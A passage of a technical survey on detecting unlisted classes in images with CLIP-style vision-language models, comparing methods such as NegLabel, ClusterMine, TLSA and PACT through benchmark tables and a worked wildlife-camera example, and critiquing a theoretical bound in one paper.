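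Some of ZOC's errors involved new classes that resemble known ones. It gave tractors fairly low OOD scores because they also matched "school bus" and "go-kart", and it confused some koalas with orangutans. In another case, it missed a picture of guacamole, a new class, because it assigned most of the probability to the known class "frying pan".

ZOC performed poorly on ImageNet. Jiang and colleagues rebuilt it with stronger models, using LLaVA to describe the images and ChatGPT to remove words similar to ImageNet class names. This version's FPR95 was 85.2%, almost twice that of MCM. Ming and colleagues improved ZOC's decoder and added a filter, but MCM still outperformed it on all four OOD collections when the known list had 20 ImageNet classes. ZOC is now mainly of historical interest, but later methods kept its central idea of adding candidate names to the softmax.

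### Names from a word list

Jiang and colleagues' own method, NegLabel, uses the same candidate names for every image. It selects them from WordNet, a lexical database, before processing any images.

1. Take tens of thousands of nouns and adjectives from WordNet and embed each one with CLIP's text encoder.
2. Measure how far each word is from the known class names closest to it.
3. Keep the 10,000 words that are farthest away. These are the negative labels.
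4. Divide them at random into 100 groups of 100, compute an image's known share with each group separately, and average the results.

Choosing the words takes a few minutes on one graphics card, and scoring adds about a millisecond per image. The table shows FPR95 with ImageNet's classes as the known classes.

| Method | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
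| MCM | 32.2% | 38.8% | 46.2% | 58.5% | 43.9% |
| ZOC, rebuilt | 87.3% | 81.5% | 73.1% | 98.9% | 85.2% |
| NegLabel | 1.9% | 20.5% | 35.6% | 43.6% | 25.4% |
| True OOD names | 1.5% | 7.1% | 25.3% | 24.9% | 14.7% |

NegLabel is nearly perfect on iNaturalist. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to the difference in subject, since ImageNet has many animals and foods while this iNaturalist collection contains plants. Scenes are harder because they often include objects from the known classes. Even with the true names, the detector accepted a quarter of the Places images as known.

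To explain why so many names help, the paper uses a simplified model in which each negative label matches a known-class image with probability $p_1$ and an OOD image with a higher probability $p_2$, independently of the other labels. With $M$ labels, the gap between the average numbers of matches grows in proportion to $M$, but the random variation around each average grows only in proportion to $\sqrt{M}$. Suppose $p_1$ is 1% and $p_2$ is 2%. With 1,000 labels, known images average 10 matches and OOD images 20, and a threshold that accepts 95% of known images also accepts about 15% of OOD images. With 10,000 labels, the averages are 100 and 200, and a threshold set the same way accepts almost no OOD images.

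Real names are not independent. An image that matches "wolverine" is likely to match "weasel" too, so the second match adds little information. The supply of suitable words is also limited. The next table compares words chosen by the filter with words drawn at random from WordNet.

| Number of names | FPR95, filtered | FPR95, random |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 99.2% | 45.0% |
| 200 | 46.2% | 41.0% |
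| 1,000 | 36.1% | 35.7% |
| 10,000 | 25.4% | 34.7% |
| 50,000 | 31.7% | 34.0% |

The 100 most distant words are almost useless, with an AUROC of 0.53. Jiang and colleagues explain that these words are far from everything, including the OOD images. The filter helps once the list also includes words at moderate distances, but its advantage shrinks when the list covers nearly the whole dictionary. Random words already worked quite well, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from covering many subjects rather than choosing the right words.

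The source of the added names also matters. Using English Wikipedia article titles gave an FPR95 of 47.8%, worse than the 43.9% for MCM, which adds no names. With these titles, 86.7% of the Textures images passed as known classes. Many of the titles name people, places and works, which may explain why they describe surfaces poorly.

### Phrases, language models and names suited to each image

A larger dictionary mostly adds synonyms and rare words, so Chen, Gao and Xu (2024), in *Conjugated Semantic Pool Improves OOD Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models*, instead combine adjectives with broad categories to form phrases such as "striped creature". Each phrase can match images from many classes, although it is not a normal class name. Adding these phrases to the word list lowered the average FPR95 on the ImageNet benchmark to 17.5%, which is 7.9 points below NegLabel. Jiang and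 colleagues obtained 14.7% with the true names, so guessing better names may bring little further improvement on this benchmark.

At the reserve, "striped creature" could match images of badgers, which have striped faces. It would be less useful for telling one plain brown animal from another. Broad phrases also risk matching images of known classes, because "brown creature" fits most deer.

*Envisioning Outlier Exposure by Large Language Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Cao, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to suggest classes that look like the known ones. For "fox", it might suggest "jackal", "coyote" and "raccoon dog". The method, EOE, is aimed partly at OOD images that closely resemble a known class. It takes the largest probability among the known names and subtracts a fraction of the largest probability among the suggested names. In the badger example, the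 softmax gives "fox" 0.018 and "badger" 0.98. With a fraction of one quarter, the score is 0.018 − 0.245, or about −0.23. The language model is given the known names but not the images, so EOE depends on whether the new class can be guessed from those names. A badger does not look much like a deer or a fox, so the model might not suggest it.

*Reflexive Guidance* (Kim, Lee and Hwang, 2024), like ZOC, generates class names from the image itself, but it uses a generative vision-language model both to suggest the names and to make the decision. The model first proposes classes similar and dissimilar to what the image shows. A second prompt then adds these names to the known list and asks the model to classify the image. Given the badger photograph, the model could suggest "badger" even if nobody had thought of badgers in advance. This method takes more computation than NegLabel because a large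 model has to process every image twice, whereas NegLabel compares embeddings that it has already computed.

### When a candidate name fits a known class

Names generated from an image will most likely fit that image, even if it belongs to a known class. Suppose the known classes are "deer" and "fox", and a photograph of a deer has a similarity of 0.27 to "deer" and 0.21 to "fox". With only these names, the probability of "deer" is above 0.99. If the generative model adds "roe deer", with a similarity of 0.29, the known classes' share of the probability falls to 0.12. The detector then flags a known animal as new, even though the generated name is correct.

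Esmaeilpour and colleagues report an error of this kind. Their known list included "espresso", but the decoder, which had learned its vocabulary from COCO captions, produced "coffee" for one espresso picture. The high probability of "coffee" led ZOC to treat the picture as OOD. Jiang and colleagues had the same problem when LLaVA generated "dog" for an Alaskan malamute. A generated name can take probability away from the known name whether it is more specific, like "roe deer", or more general, like "dog".

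The candidate may also describe something else in the picture. If the deer is standing in a forest and "forest" has a similarity of 0.26, the known share is 0.73, even though "forest" describes the background and not the deer.

These collisions can also cause the detector to miss new classes. Suppose 10% of the reserve's deer and fox photographs have a known share of 0.12 because of a colliding name. To accept 95% of known images, the reserve must lower its threshold to about 0.12 or less. The badger photograph that matched "raccoon" had a known share of 0.13, so the detector would accept it. FPR95 includes this effect because its threshold depends on the known images. A detector with a fixed threshold would keep rejecting those deer and fox photographs.

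### What the filters cost

NegLabel's distance filter can remove "roe deer" because its text embedding is close to that of "deer". Suppose the similarity to the nearest known name is 0.92 for "roe deer", 0.82 for "badger" and 0.55 for "teapot". If the filter keeps words below 0.85, it removes "roe deer" and keeps "badger". If it keeps only words below 0.75, it also removes "badger". The badger photograph might have a similarity of only 0.12 to "teapot", so its known share would be almost exactly 1.

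No cut-off works in every case, because text similarity does not distinguish a synonym from a neighbouring class. If the known list said "red deer" instead of "deer", a roe deer would be a new species and the reserve would want the detector to flag it. The photograph would be equally similar to "roe deer" under either list, so the person who wrote the list has to decide whether the known class includes roe deer.

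NegLabel's filter may also keep a synonym for a known class if the list of known names is long and that class is isolated. When the filter measures a word's distance to the known names, it skips roughly the closest 5% of them so that a few unusual class names do not distort the ranking. With 1,000 ImageNet classes, about 50 names may therefore be closer to the word than the measured distance. Using the distance to the closest name instead made little difference on the benchmark, with an FPR95 of 26.8% rather than 25.4%.

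Dividing the names into groups partly protects against the remaining synonyms. Suppose "roe deer" is in one of NegLabel's 100 groups and no other candidate comes close to matching the deer photograph. The known share is 0.12 in that group and nearly 1 in the other 99, so the average is 0.991. On the ImageNet benchmark, grouping lowered FPR95 from 28.2% to 25.4%.

Grouping also weakens the effect of a correct match. If "badger" were the only candidate that matched the badger photograph, the known share would be 0.02 in one group and nearly 1 in the rest, for an average of 0.990. The badger and the deer would then be almost impossible to tell apart. NegLabel works when an OOD image matches many candidates in different groups, which is likely for a plant compared against a list of animals and objects. It is less suited to an OOD image that matches only one precise name.

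Jiang and colleagues tested related classes by splitting ImageNet into smaller sets. ImageNet-10 and ImageNet-20 contain similar classes, such as dogs in one and wolves in the other.

| Known classes | OOD images | MCM, FPR95 | NegLabel, FPR95 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet-10 | ImageNet-20 | 6.0% | 5.1% |
| ImageNet-20 | ImageNet-10 | 13.0% | 4.6% |
| ImageNet-100 | ImageNet-10 | 60.0% | 40.2% |
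| ImageNet-100 | Plants, scenes and textures | 32.6% | 12.8% |

NegLabel was better than MCM in every row, so the filter did not remove all the useful names. But with 100 known classes, NegLabel accepted about three times as many images from ImageNet-10 as from the plants, scenes and textures. A new species at the reserve is closer to the harder test, ImageNet-10, so an average over the four usual collections would probably overstate how well the detector would work there.

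Alternatively, the detector could check how the names are related instead of how similar they are. A language model could classify "roe deer" as a kind of deer, much as the judge that Angheben and colleagues used could classify an answer as more specific than the reference label. The detector would then add the probability of "roe deer" to the known share and keep "badger" as a candidate. This would handle the deer photograph correctly, but it would depend on the language model correctly identifying what each known class includes.

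### Sensitivity to the wording of prompts

The template, or the sentence placed around a class name, affects detection as well as classification. Jiang and colleagues compared several templates for NegLabel on the ImageNet benchmark, using the same template for the known and candidate names.

| Template | AUROC | FPR95 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "A dark photo of a [name]." | 0.865 | 54.0% |
| "A blurry photo of a [name]." | 0.887 | 46.6% |
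| "A photo of a [name]." | 0.913 | 36.8% |
| "A good photo of a [name]." | 0.923 | 32.7% |
| "[name]." | 0.937 | 28.3% |
| "The nice [name]." | 0.942 | 25.4% |

Changing the template cut the share of OOD images accepted from 54.0% to 25.4%. Switching from "A photo of a" to "The nice" helped mostly on Textures, where FPR95 fell from 72.1% to 43.6%. On iNaturalist, FPR95 rose slightly, from 1.7% to 1.9%. The bare name also beat "A photo of a", which is the opposite of the result for ordinary classification, so a template that works well for one task may work poorly for the other.

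Jiang and colleagues suggest that neutral words make the known and candidate names more alike, which lowers the quality of the names that pass the filter. They also think a word like "blurry" may increase the similarity between OOD images and the known names. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment changed the list of negative labels and the scoring at the same time, so it cannot separate the two effects.

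Part of NegLabel's 18.5-point lead over MCM comes from its prompt template. MCM had an FPR95 of 43.9% with a template close to "A photo of a". With "A photo of a", NegLabel scored 36.8%, which is 7.1 points lower, and changing the template to "The nice" lowered its score by another 11.4 points. MCM might also have improved with different wording, so the full difference should not be credited to the negative labels.

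Averaging several templates is less sensitive to the choice of template. With a larger version of CLIP, Ming and colleagues averaged the text embeddings from five templates and reduced MCM's FPR95 from 38.2% to 35.2%. This was slightly better than averaging 80 templates from the original CLIP paper. One of the five was "A blurry photo of a", which had performed badly on its own with NegLabel. Averaging adds no computation per image because it is done before any images arrive.

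A later study, *An Empirical Analysis of VLM-based OOD Detection* (Lee, Cao and colleagues, 2025), tested changes to both images and prompts. Its detector compares an image with the known names and with general phrases such as "an unrelated object". Using versions of CLIP on ImageNet and the same four OOD collections, the researchers found that detection was fairly stable when they added noise to the images but highly sensitive to rewording of the prompts. Corrupting the text also made detection considerably worse. They conclude that the text is the more fragile input. Formally, they state that rewording the prompts will probably change performance by more than some amount $\epsilon$, but they don't specify $\epsilon$. The results for NegLabel's templates give a better idea of how large the change can be.

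A method that is stable under image noise can still be sensitive to other changes in appearance. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the known ImageNet photographs with sketches of the same classes, MCM's average FPR95 rose from 43.9% to 70.1%, while NegLabel's rose from 25.4% to 27.4%. They attribute the difference to NegLabel's adding up the probabilities of all the known names. If CLIP confuses a sketch of a husky with a malamute, the sketch still has a high known share, although its largest single probability is low. On photographs chosen because a standard network misclassifies them, both methods had a much higher FPR95 than on the original photographs, at 43.2% for NegLabel and 80.9% for MCM. The OOD photographs stayed the same in these tests, whereas snow at the reserve would affect the badgers and cars as well.

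The reserve can use its labelled deer and fox photographs to check how many known animals each template would reject, but not how many badgers the detector would miss. It should set a new threshold whenever it changes the wording or adds candidate names, because either change can shift every score. In the benchmarks, "The nice" performed best on plants, scenes and textures, but it may not be the best choice for unlisted mammals.

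## Recovering the missing classes from a batch of unlabelled images

The detectors in the previous section process each photograph separately, but the reserve has a whole month of photographs, say 1,000, of which 200 show badgers. A single odd photograph could be a badger, a blurred fox or a deer seen from behind, but 200 photographs that look alike and match neither known class are much better evidence of a new class.

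Suppose a batch contains 800 photographs of deer and foxes and 200 of badgers. If a generative model gives a wrong, unlisted name to 2% of the deer and fox photographs, that makes 16 stray answers, perhaps including "dog" twice and "log" once. If it also names 80% of the badgers correctly, "badger" appears 160 times. Scattered errors would almost never produce the same name that often.

Naming a group of images by vote can also be more reliable than naming each image separately. Suppose CLIP matches 40% of badger photographs to "badger" and 20% each to "skunk", "raccoon" and "polecat". In a group of 200 badger photographs, "badger" gets about 80 votes and each of the other names about 40. If the errors are independent, the chance that another name wins is under one in a thousand.

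Voting does not correct errors that the whole group shares. If 45% of badgers matched "skunk" and 40% matched "badger", a larger group would only make "skunk" more likely to win. One parked car can also trigger the camera thirty times, and those photographs can form a tight group of their own. Counting separate visits instead of photographs would help.

### Describing the difference between two months

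*Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language* (2023) introduced VisDiff, an early method that used whole sets of images by describing how two sets differ. VisDiff captions the images, has a language model propose differences based on the captions, and ranks the proposals with CLIP. For images from the months before and after the badgers arrived, the proposals might include "badgers", "snow on the ground" and "more pictures taken at night".

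VisDiff can therefore describe covariate shift as well as new classes, which the methods below do not attempt. But its output is a ranked list of descriptions, and a person still has to identify which ones name a class. The paper warns that VisDiff can miss meaningful differences and should not be used without a person to interpret the results.

### ClusterMine

*ClusterMine* (Adaloglou, Asker and colleagues, 2025) uses groups of images to recover a list of class names. It needs a set of unlabelled images and a large word list.

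1. Cluster the images by their CLIP embeddings, using more clusters than there are likely to be classes.
2. Match every image to the most similar word in the list.
3. Let the images in each cluster vote, and give the cluster the winning word as its name.
4. Put the winning words on the list of known names and treat all other words as negative labels. Score new images by their known share, as NegLabel does.

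For ImageNet, the researchers used about 79,000 nouns and adjectives from WordNet and 4,000 clusters (about 320 training images per cluster). Different clusters can get the same word, so the 4,000 clusters produced only about 1,500 names. The user therefore needs only a rough overestimate of the number of classes.

The table shows results for a large CLIP model (ViT-H), averaged over six OOD datasets. PLP is an earlier method that trains a simple classifier on CLIP's predictions.

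| Method | Given the true class names | AUROC | FPR95 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MCM | Yes | 0.925 | 35.2% |
| NegLabel, 10,000 negative labels | Yes | 0.893 | 42.2% |
| NegLabel, 40,000 negative labels | Yes | 0.923 | 35.3% |
| PLP | Yes | 0.945 | 27.3% |
| ClusterMine | No | 0.946 | 25.3% |

ClusterMine did clearly better than MCM (an AUROC of 94.56% against 92.46%), even though MCM had the true class names. ClusterMine's lead over PLP was small.

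Part of the advantage over MCM comes from the negative labels. When Adaloglou and colleagues kept the true names and used the rest of the word list as negative labels, FPR95 fell from 35.2% to 32.0%. Replacing the true names with 1,000 mined ones lowered it to 30.7%, and using about 1,500 mined names lowered it to the final 25.3%. Adding the 500 words most similar to the true names raised FPR95 from 32.0% to 32.8%, so a longer list does not help by itself. The mined names probably help because they describe what the images show, including things that ImageNet's labels leave out.

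ClusterMine can detect new classes well even when it recovers few of the correct class names. The mined list contained 76% of ImageNet's class names, and the reported scores imply that only about half of the mined names were ImageNet classes. With a different list of 270,000 words, ClusterMine recovered 28% of the class names, but its AUROC was 0.929. Many of the true names were missing from that list, and adding them raised recovery to 70% and AUROC to 0.941. AUROC is therefore a poor guide for a reserve that wants to know which species has arrived.

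The results also depend on the model and the type of OOD image. With a smaller CLIP model, ClusterMine reached an average AUROC of 0.803 on OOD images that resemble the known classes, compared with 0.767 for AdaNeg, a method that adjusts its negative labels as OOD images arrive. On more distant OOD images, such as plants and textures, AdaNeg did better, with 0.964 compared with 0.896 for ClusterMine. The comparison is rough because AdaNeg uses test images that ClusterMine does not see. ClusterMine's FPR95 was still 61.3% on the similar images, where it had the higher AUROC.

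### What happens if the batch contains cars

ClusterMine assumes that the images it mines are all in-distribution. This is largely true of ImageNet's training images, but not of a month of trail-camera photographs. If 10% of the photographs show badgers and 10% show cars, both "badger" and "car" are likely to be chosen as cluster names and added to the list of known names, and the detector would then accept every car as in-distribution.

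Mining only the reserve's old labelled photographs would avoid the cars but miss the badgers. A safer approach would be to run the first three steps on the new month's photographs and have someone check the selected words before adding any to the list.

The number of clusters also matters in a small batch. With five clusters for 1,000 photographs, ten cars would probably be grouped with animals and outvoted. With a hundred clusters, they could form the majority in one. The same applies to ten badgers, so a cluster count low enough to exclude rare contaminants also excludes rare species.

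### Removing names that duplicate known classes

A mined word can also be another name for a known class, such as "roe deer" for "deer". *Training-Free Label Space Alignment for Universal Domain Adaptation* (Lee, An and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem for universal domain adaptation, where the known classes come from one set of images and the new images look different, for example sketches instead of photographs. The new images may also lack some known classes and contain new ones. The paper's method, TLSA, filters generated names in several steps.

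1. BLIP, a generative vision-language model, answers five differently worded questions about each image, and the most common answer becomes its name.
2. WordNet identifies synonyms of the known class names, and the method removes them.
3. CLIP ranks the known and generated names for each image. The method takes the top five and keeps those above a cut-off. If a known name remains, the image counts as known. Otherwise, it counts as new and adds one to the tally for its BLIP name.
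4. The method drops every new name whose tally is no more than 1% of the largest tally for any class.
5. CLIP classifies all the images against the known names and the surviving new ones.

The cut-off in step 3 is the lower of two values, the average of the five similarities and the similarity just below the largest gap. Suppose a deer photograph has similarities of 0.29 to "roe deer", 0.27 to "deer", 0.21 to "fox", 0.20 to "badger" and 0.19 to "skunk". The average is 0.232 and the largest gap is between 0.27 and 0.21, so the cut-off is 0.21. "Roe deer" and "deer" remain, and the photograph counts as known even though "roe deer" matched better.

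Suppose a badger photograph has similarities of 0.28 to "badger", 0.27 to "skunk", 0.24 to "fox" and 0.22 to both deer names. The cut-off is 0.24, which leaves only "badger" and "skunk", so the photograph counts as new. If its similarity to "skunk" were 0.23, the cut-off would drop to 0.238, "fox" would remain, and the badger would count as a known animal. The rule is designed to favour known classes, and the result can depend on a name that is wrong for the image.

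Lee and colleagues tested TLSA on four datasets of everyday objects in different visual styles. They report the H-score, the harmonic mean of accuracy on known classes and accuracy on new ones, with all new classes counted as one. These are the results when some known classes were absent and new ones were present:

| Dataset | Best earlier method | TLSA | TLSA without step 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
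| Office31 | 91.7 | 89.9 | 90.0 |
| Office-Home | 86.3 | 91.3 | 89.8 |
| VisDA | 82.8 | 86.3 | 47.3 |
| DomainNet | 65.6 | 75.4 | 71.6 |

Without any training, TLSA did better than the earlier methods on three of the four datasets. The frequency filter made little difference on Office31 but was essential on VisDA, probably because VisDA has about 55,000 real photographs and only 12 classes, so many stray names can appear.

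The H-score does not measure whether the names are correct. In one Office31 test with 11 new classes, seven of the true names appeared in TLSA's list. The list also had "pencil" alongside "pen" and "recycle bin" alongside "trash can", as well as unrelated names such as "bat". Before filtering, BLIP had labelled a computer monitor "Panasonic" and a backpack "bag". Lee and colleagues warn that the method may not suit fine-grained classes, because it relies on BLIP and CLIP to recognise them.

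TLSA does not need to be given the number of new classes, but its frequency filter limits how rare they can be. A new species needs at least six photographs to stay on the list in a month with 560 fox photographs, and more than 100 in a month with 10,000. A longer recording period therefore doesn't necessarily make a rare species easier to find.

### Grouping images without naming them

Generalized category discovery means sorting unlabelled images into known classes and new groups at the same time. Most methods learn the known classes from labelled images taken under the same conditions. *Test-Time Generalized Category Discovery* (Mishra, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) introduces PACT, which starts with the names of the known classes instead of labelled images, and sorts a stream of images whose appearance has changed.

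1. CLIP classifies the first 1,024 images using the known names. Each prediction gets a weight equal to the difference between its two highest probabilities.
2. The method makes small adjustments to the image encoder so that it fits the more heavily weighted predictions better.
3. It averages the embeddings of the images assigned to each known class, using the same weights. The result is the class's prototype.
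4. It picks starting prototypes for the new groups from among the 1,024 images, favouring those far from every existing prototype.
5. Each image then joins the nearest prototype, known or new, and the prototypes shift gradually as more images arrive.

Step 4 picks an image with probability proportional to its squared distance from the nearest prototype. This squared distance is $2(1-s)$, where $s$ is the cosine similarity between the image and the prototype. A fox with a similarity of 0.9 to the fox prototype has a squared distance of 0.2. A badger with a similarity of 0.6 to its nearest prototype has a squared distance of 0.8, so it is four times as likely as the fox to start a new group.

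PACT uses averaged images for the known classes because CLIP's image–image and image–text similarities are on different scales. On DomainNet, using text embeddings instead lowered overall accuracy from 46.6% to 34.1%.

The weights offer limited protection against images of unlisted classes when the list of known names is short. If CLIP labels a badger photograph 88% "fox" and 12% "deer", the photograph gets a weight of 0.76. It then counts almost as much as a clear fox photograph in the fox prototype, and pulls the prototype towards badgers.

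In the experiments, half of the classes were known and half were new. Mishra and colleagues compared PACT with seven methods that they had adapted to the task. On DomainNet, PACT assigned 46.9% of images correctly, compared with 22.6% for the best of the other methods. On heavily corrupted bird photographs, it reached 18.2% with CLIP and 45.5% with BioCLIP 2, the model trained on biological images. For new bird species alone, accuracy rose from 15.1% with CLIP to 34.3% with BioCLIP 2.

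These scores depend on information that the reserve would not have. PACT's groups have no names, so the researchers used the true labels to find the best match between groups and classes. In the main experiments, they also gave every method the true number of new classes. In a separate test, they estimated this number by trying different numbers of clusters, choosing the number that gave the best-separated clusters, and subtracting the number of known classes.

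| Dataset | New classes | Estimated | Accuracy on new classes, true number | Accuracy on new classes, estimated number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted | 50 | 27 | 24.6% | 19.6% |
| DomainNet | 173 | 135 | 40.2% | 39.0% |
| ImageNet, corrupted | 500 | 113 | 19.6% | 14.1% |

All three estimates were too low, so some new classes had to share a group. PACT still had the highest overall accuracy in these tests, but the number of groups it finds is not a reliable count of new species.

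### Asking a person about selected images

A person can correctly name a class that a model would misname, and can also say whether the class matters. In *Segmentation Assisted Incremental Test Time Adaptation in an Open World* (Sreenivas and Biswas, 2025), the system can send a person up to 10 of every 1,000 images to identify. If the person names a new class, the system adds that name to CLIP's list and uses it for later images.

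The selection method SegAssist first picks images for which CLIP's highest probability is below 20%. It then compares small patches of each image with the five most likely class names and the word "background". If over 95% of the image matches "background" best, it asks the person. The idea is that an object from a known class should match its own name, while an object from a new class should match none of the names.

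The list initially contained four-fifths of the classes. The table gives the harmonic mean of two accuracies, one on the listed classes and one on the initially unlisted classes, using CLIP without further adaptation. ImageNet-R contains artistic versions of ImageNet classes, ImageNet-A contains photographs that standard networks misclassify, and the other two datasets are parts of DomainNet.

| How the system chose images to ask about | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A | Clipart | Painting |
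| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At random | 49.6 | 23.6 | 22.0 | 32.5 |
| Low confidence only | 62.9 | 24.6 | 47.7 | 70.6 |
| SegAssist | 64.1 | 23.9 | 49.1 | 71.2 |

Most of the improvement came from asking about low-confidence images. The background check added about one point on three datasets and slightly reduced the score on ImageNet-A. It is a weak filter because most low-confidence images pass it, whether or not their class is listed. In the two datasets where Sreenivas and Biswas report these figures, at least 84% of low-confidence images from listed classes were mostly "background", and the share for new classes was less than 10 points higher.

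SegAssist also tends to skip new classes that resemble known ones. If patches of a badger match "fox", the photograph fails the background check. The reserve would also need a different confidence threshold, because with only two names, the higher probability is always at least 50%.

Careful selection matters most for rare classes. If 20% of the photographs show badgers, asking about ten random photographs gives an 89% chance of including at least one badger. If only 1% do, the chance is below 10%. The reserve could also cluster the month's photographs first and ask about one from each group, which would avoid asking repeatedly about the same kind of animal.

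### Recomputing the proportions

Once "badger" is on the list, CLIP can classify the month's photographs as deer, foxes or badgers. The papers above measure how well their methods detect or classify images, not how well they estimate class proportions. The estimators from earlier sections can do that, but they need to know how often the extended classifier makes each kind of error. Suppose these are its error rates:

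| True class | Labelled "deer" | Labelled "fox" | Labelled "badger" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deer | 90% | 8% | 2% |
| Fox | 5% | 85% | 10% |
| Badger | 5% | 15% | 80% |

In the month with 24% deer, 56% foxes and 20% badgers, the classifier labels 25.4% of the photographs "deer", 52.5% "fox" and 22.1% "badger". The badger figure is close to the true share only because its two kinds of error nearly cancel. The classifier misses 40 of the 200 badgers but labels 61 deer and foxes as badgers.

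Black-box shift estimation would return the exact proportions if the reserve knew all nine rates. The reserve can measure the rates for deer and foxes with its old labelled photographs, as long as the animals still look the same, but it has no labelled photographs of badgers. If it assumed that the classifier recognises every badger, the correction would remove the deer and foxes mistaken for badgers but would not add back the badgers that the classifier missed.

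The error is larger if the new class has a poor name. Suppose the list contains "skunk" instead of "badger", and CLIP assigns only 50% of badgers to "skunk", 45% to "fox" and 5% to "deer". The rates for real deer and foxes stay the same.

| Name on the list | Share of labels | Corrected, assuming no missed badgers | Corrected with measured badger rates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "badger" | 22.1% | 15.6% | 20% |
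| "skunk" | 16.1% | 8.9% | 20% |

Both names give the correct share once the badger rates are measured, because the equations depend on how the classifier uses a label, not on what the label means. However, the estimate based on "skunk" would be noisier.

Measuring the badger rates only on photographs from a cluster named "badger" would make the rates too high and the estimated share too low, because those are the badgers that CLIP recognises most easily. A random sample of the new month's photographs avoids this bias. Labelling a sample of 300 would provide about 60 badgers, but it would also give the badger share directly, with a margin of about 4.5 percentage points. The measured rates would therefore be most useful in later months, when the reserve could reuse them without labelling another sample.

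Other naming errors affect the proportions differently. If the list contains both "deer" and "roe deer", the 24% of deer might be split into 11% and 13%, and adding the two restores the total. If one group contains two new species, their combined proportion may be right, but someone has to look at the photographs again to separate them. If a frequency filter removes "badger", the classifier will again count badgers as deer and foxes.

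Keeping an unwanted class on the list while counting can also help. Suppose the month's images are 24% deer, 56% foxes, 10% badgers and 10% cars. The classifier has to label the cars as animals if "car" is missing from the list. Including "car" lets the reserve estimate all four shares and then remove the cars, which makes badgers 11.1% of the animals.

PULSE can provide a check on the total, because it estimates the combined share of all unlisted classes without using their names. If it gives 20% for this month but the estimates for "badger" and "car" add up to only 12%, the classifier may be labelling some badgers and cars as deer or foxes, or there may be another class that nobody has named. PULSE's errors could also explain part of the difference, so the reserve would need to look at some of the photographs to find the cause.

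## Generating training images of unseen classes

A reserve may know the name of a new class, such as "badger", but still have no labelled photographs of it. A text-to-image model can generate images of the class instead. Some methods use such images as examples of new classes that a classifier should recognise, while others use them as examples of inputs that it should reject.

### Pictures of classes to recognise

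The simplest approach is to compare a photograph with generated images of each class instead of with class names. *Can Synthetic Images Serve as Effective and Efficient Class Prototypes?* (2025) does this, using a language model to write the prompts for the image generator. The paper also warns that such generators sometimes produce images of the wrong class.

In *Beyond the Seen* (2025), Fan, Mao and colleagues fine-tune CLIP with generated images. Their method starts with 16 labelled images of each known class.

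1. Build a tree over the known classes, using WordNet or a language model to find their broader categories. Tench, goldfish and ray all go under "fish".
2. Add missing siblings, such as salmon and shark, and keep the one whose text embedding is closest to that of the known class. For tench, this is salmon.
3. Caption the known-class images with a generative vision-language model and keep the eight captions that best fit the images. A language model then condenses these into three captions for the new class, with a similar style and setting.
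4. Generate pictures from the new captions with Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model.
5. Fine-tune CLIP by adjusting a few extra inputs to its two encoders, using the known-class images and the generated pictures.

In the paper's example, a caption about a man holding a golden-coloured tench becomes one about a young angler holding a salmon. The new caption also mentions a "golden color", which suits a tench better than a salmon.

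The fine-tuning step combines three losses. The first is the ordinary classification error on labelled known-class images. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between CLIP's predictions on known-class images and on generated new-class images, so training makes the two sets of predictions more alike. The third penalizes differences between the features of real and generated images of the known classes. The method applies the last two losses only once every eight batches, and only to the most similar batches, because forcing very different batches to agree can do harm. Without this restriction, accuracy on the new classes of EuroSAT, a satellite image dataset, fell from 87.9% to 76.9%.

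Fan and colleagues tested the method on 11 datasets, treating half of each dataset's classes as known and half as new. In the usual version of this test, the model receives the names of the new classes and chooses only among them, so it does not have to detect that an image belongs to a new class. The method's average accuracy on new classes was 80.52%, compared with 76.10% for PromptSRC, the fine-tuning method they built on, and 74.22% for CLIP without fine-tuning. The gain over PromptSRC was 14 points on EuroSAT and 0.01 points on ImageNet. Without EuroSAT, the average gain would have been 3.5 points instead of 4.4.

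### A bound with no term for the real classes

The paper also offers a theoretical guarantee. Let $E$, $S$ and $U$ be the distributions of generated new-class images, known-class images and real new-class images, each with their labels. Let $m$ be the number of known-class images and $d$ a distance between distributions. Theorem 1 states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$d(E, U) \le \sqrt{\frac{d(E, S)}{2m-1}} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{\delta} + \frac{5}{2}\ln m + 8}{2m-1}}.$$

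The left side of the bound measures how far the generated pictures are from the real new class. But $U$ does not appear on the right side, so the bound is the same whether the new class is badgers or cars.

The theorem can't be true as stated. The paper says that it holds for any distance, including total variation, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. Suppose the reserve has 10,000 photographs of deer and foxes and generates pictures of wolves. Even if $d(E, S)$ were 1, the right side would be only about 0.05 at 95% confidence. The generated wolves would therefore have to be within 0.05 of real badgers if the new class were badgers, and within 0.05 of real cars if it were cars. Badgers and cars would then be within 0.1 of each other, and no classifier could tell them apart more than about 55% of the time.

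The appendix does not supply an assumption that would repair it. It first bounds the distance from the generated images to the whole open world $O$, which contains both known and new classes:

$$d(E, O) \le d(E, S) + \sqrt{\frac{d(E, S)}{2m-1}} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{\delta} + \frac{5}{2}\ln m + 8}{2m-1}}.$$

It then replaces $O$ with $U$ and drops the first term on the right, stating only that the theorem follows directly. For a fixed $d(E, S)$, the dropped term is the only one that doesn't shrink as $m$ grows.

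The first bound is doubtful too. Its proof relies on a Chernoff bound, which limits how far an average over a random sample is likely to fall from the true value. The Chernoff bound would apply here only if the known-class images were a random sample of the open world, but they contain none of the new classes.

The main text comes closer to linking the generated classes to real ones. It defines the generated labels as those that, added to the known labels, complete the open-world list, so the generated classes are the real new classes by definition. But correct names would not guarantee realistic pictures, as the golden salmon shows.

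Theorem 2 concerns CLIP's predictions and does refer to the real classes. Its bound includes the term $-\ln(|Y_e|/|Y_u|)$, where $|Y_e|$ is the number of generated classes and $|Y_u|$ is the number of real new classes. If the method generates only one of four real new classes, this term is 1.39 regardless of how many images it generates. The theorem also assumes that every generated class is one of the real new ones, so it gives no guarantee if the reserve generates images of wolves but the new animals are badgers.

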